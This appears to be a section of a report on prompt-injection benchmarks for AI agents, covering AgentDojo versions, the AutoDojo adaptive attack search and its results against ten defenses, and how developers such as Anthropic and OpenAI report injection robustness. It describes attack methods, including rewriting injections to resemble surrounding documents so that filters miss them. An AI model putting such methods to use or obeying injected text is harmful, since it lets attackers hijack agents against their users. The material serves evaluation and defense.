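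On five of the attacker's goals, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every goal had a 57% chance on each independent attempt, the attacker would achieve nearly all of them at least once in 25 attempts. The smaller rise shows that some goals were much harder than others. CAISI recommends reporting goals separately because of this variation and because an agent that sends a harmless email to a stranger does less damage than one that runs malicious software.

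The two institutes did not publish their new attacks. UK AISI maintains its own public version of the benchmark from Debenedetti and colleagues, but the only attack it includes is the "important message" template from 2024. A developer who runs this version unmodified therefore uses the old attack, even though both institutes have better ones.

This version also gives different results. With the same template, GPT-4o had an ASR of 31.4%, compared with 47.7% on the original leaderboard, although the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were close (8.5% and 7.3%). UK AISI uses a later version of the tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Releasing a new version costs little compared with running a contest, but papers that use AgentDojo need to specify the version and its maintainer.

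### AutoDojo writes attacks for each defense

*AutoDojo* uses a program instead of contestants to write new injections for each combination of agent and defense. It keeps the tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The attacker can't see the model, the defense or the user's request. It learns only how often an injection worked, which a real thief could learn by counting the payments that arrive.

Agents working on many different requests may read the same planted text. AutoDojo therefore scores an injection x by the number of cases, out of a set C, in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal g:

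S(x) = Σ over c in C of 1[the agent performs g in case c after reading x]

The search begins with a ranked list of existing attacks and runs for six rounds. In each round, a language model first reads the list and guesses what kind of defense is active and why some attacks did better than others. It then generates one new injection, usually by revising a successful one or combining two. Its instructions suggest direct commands, ordinary prose, imitation conversations, text made to resemble the surrounding document, or mixtures of these. The defended agent then reads the new injection, and the number of successes is added to the list as feedback.

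Suppose ten user tasks involve reading the same bill. A direct command succeeds in none of them and a polite note succeeds in three. The model might attribute the difference to a filter that removes commands, then rewrite the note to look like part of the bill. If that version succeeds in six tasks, it goes to the top of the list and the next round builds on it.

AutoDojo tested ten defenses on agents built from five models. The table shows its results, in percent, for GPT-4o-mini on three of AgentDojo's environments. It left out the Workspace environment because agents there often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. The fixed attack in the table is the "important message" template.

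| Defense | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, AutoDojo | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 52.4 | 66.7 |
| Reminder | 39.3 | 40.4 | 68.4 |
| Marking the data | 51.7 | 46.8 | 59.6 |
| PromptGuard | 54.2 | 49.4 | 63.2 |
| PIGuard | 0.0 | 28.0 | 43.9 |
| ProtectAI | 7.2 | 15.4 | 47.4 |
| DataFilter | 12.6 | 33.4 | 64.9 |
| Progent | 8.2 | 7.7 | 63.2 |
| DRIFT | 2.6 | 6.4 | 49.1 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.3 |
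| ROPE | 6.4 | 4.4 | 59.6 |

PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter try to remove injections from what the agent reads, and all three did much worse against AutoDojo than against the template. The last four defenses restrict what the agent can do. Progent, for example, turns the user's request into rules about which tool calls to allow, and ROPE blocks a sensitive call if its details came from untrusted text. Rewording an injection did little to get past these restrictions.

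Progent reduced benign utility by only 3.5 percentage points here, but on AgentDyn it cut the share of ordinary tasks GPT-4o-mini completed from 46.7% to 6.7%, and an agent that can do so little is hard to misuse.

In several rows, AutoDojo did worse than the template. Its developers wanted to measure what the search added, so they required it to return a new injection even if an existing attack had scored higher. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two figures is the better estimate of the risk.

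AutoDojo was much less informative on newer models. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, it succeeded only 1.8% of the time with no defense, which left almost nothing for a defense to prevent. The search is also so expensive that the developers ran each test once and tested only two of the five models on AgentDyn.

### Vague requests

*AutoDojo* also classifies user tasks by how much the agent must fill in from text it reads. If the user asks it to change an address and gives the new one, the agent has nothing to fill in. If the user asks it to pay the bill in a certain file, the agent must get the amount and recipient from the file. If the user asks it to do everything on an online to-do list, the agent must get even the choice of actions from the list.

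With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the request was fully specified, 31.1% where some details were open, and 54.2% where the action was open. If the user has asked the agent to do whatever a document requires, an injection can pass as ordinary content of the document, so a filter that looks for commands has little to detect. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE did not show this pattern, and attack success rates against them stayed at or below 11% in every group.

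The figure for the vaguest requests comes from only 24 cases built on four user tasks. AgentDyn has twelve such tasks, and vague requests were easier to exploit than precise ones in only two of its three environments. Still, the finding suggests that a filter's ASR depends partly on how precisely a benchmark's user requests are worded.

### Can an adaptive attacker become a fixed target?

A developer could train a filter on AutoDojo's injections. AutoDojo's developers reply that the program would then run again and look for injections that still get through. This works if people do rerun it. But the release includes a library of injections already optimized for various models and defenses, and trying those on a new defense is quicker and cheaper than running the search. Although adapted to the defenses they were written for, these injections are a static attack on any other. Researchers had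 already used AgentDojo's templates this way.

A new AutoDojo search may also produce attacks similar to existing ones, because it starts from those attacks, chooses from a short list of styles, and mostly revises earlier attempts. A developer could build a filter for every style on the list and score well without being prepared for a different approach. Others can add attacks and styles to AutoDojo, but someone has to keep adding them.

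One of AutoDojo's experiments shows how much a score depends on the quality of the search. When the developers told the attacker why each injection had failed and gave it PIGuard's internal scores, the attacker's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. An attacker can ignore extra information, so the fall reveals a weakness in the search rather than a strength in PIGuard. The developers think the attacker optimized for getting past the filter and wrote injections that were worse at directing the agent.

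The best evidence that an adaptive attacker can become outdated comes from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that it succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.68% against Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks. In the same scenarios, this version succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 90.93% against Opus 5.

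Opus 5's result in the older test partly reflects an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, because a safety filter redirected more than half of the requests to it. Sonnet 5 answered all of its requests itself, and its ASR still rose about 65-fold in the new test. Anthropic considers the new test much harsher than real conditions, since the attacker practices on the test scenarios and gets many attempts. It still plans to make the stronger attacker its main coding benchmark. That attacker will presumably become outdated too unless Gray Swan keeps retraining it.

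### What developers report

Anthropic has changed the tests in its cards as models improved. On ART, an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a single attack attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 18% against Claude Opus 4.6, according to the summary *Prompt Injection Robustness*. A rate of 0.1% leaves little room to measure further progress. In its June 2026 card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic introduced a new prompt injection benchmark.

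The Fable 5.1 card uses attacks from Gray Swan's more recent contests. Anthropic reports that an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most others. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's general safety filters, while Gray Swan tested the others through their public services, with whatever protections those include. The card also covers Shade and an internal test of browser agents. An outsider can't fully rerun any of these tests.

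Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. It discusses jailbreaks only in general terms, saying that Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity one.

OpenAI has also moved away from common tests. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the usual robustness evaluations, so it trained its own attacking model. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol's robustness was 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. The second figure is less reassuring if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 25% of the time.

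Developers also leave out results that outsiders consider important. In early 2026 VentureBeat described a test by the security company Promptfoo in which the jailbreak success rate on GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in longer conversations. OpenAI's system card for the model had no equivalent figure.

Some of the comparative figures for Google's models come from competitors, such as the Gemini result in Anthropic's card, and some come from security companies. *FrontierBreach*, from PromptArmor (a company that shares its name with the filter described earlier), presents a commercial benchmark with computer-generated attacks. PromptArmor says that no other known benchmark has produced a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. The claim is a useful lead for other testers, but it also advertises the company's own benchmark.

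### Open tests or closed ones?

Outsiders can find mistakes more easily in public suites than in private tests. The team behind the Sanitizer could find the errors in AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench because both were open. In private testing, by contrast, Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had found an error affecting earlier cards. Claude 5 models had used extended reasoning in runs labeled "without thinking," and readers of those cards had no practical way to discover this.

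Readers also depend on how a developer presents its results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objects that Anthropic quietly reported weaker protection against prompt injection beneath a reassuring headline. The critics could make this complaint because the card contained the figures, but they could not rerun the attacks to check them.

Secrecy is meant to stop developers from tuning their defenses to the attacks. Gray Swan's arrangement only partly achieves this, because participating developers receive the attacks on their own models and may use them to improve later models, which developers outside the arrangement can't do. Anthropic says it never trains its models on its browser test environments. This is the right precaution, but readers can't verify it.

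An independent referee could ease the problem, as NIST did when it kept DARPA's test data hidden. Gray Swan is an awkward choice because AI developers sponsored its contest and use its tools. CAISI and UK AISI are better placed, since they hold the full contest data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the agency will use the data to improve its own tests. CAISI has also reported that DeepSeek's models are easier to hijack than leading American ones. Developers and foreign governments may be reluctant to accept such a ranking from a US agency if they can't examine the attacks.

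Organizers could also publish each set of attacks after a newer one replaces it, as exam boards do with past exams. Outsiders could then check past scores, and developers would gain little on the current test by training on the old one. But an old attack may still work on products people are using, so Gray Swan released only attacks that failed on every closed model.
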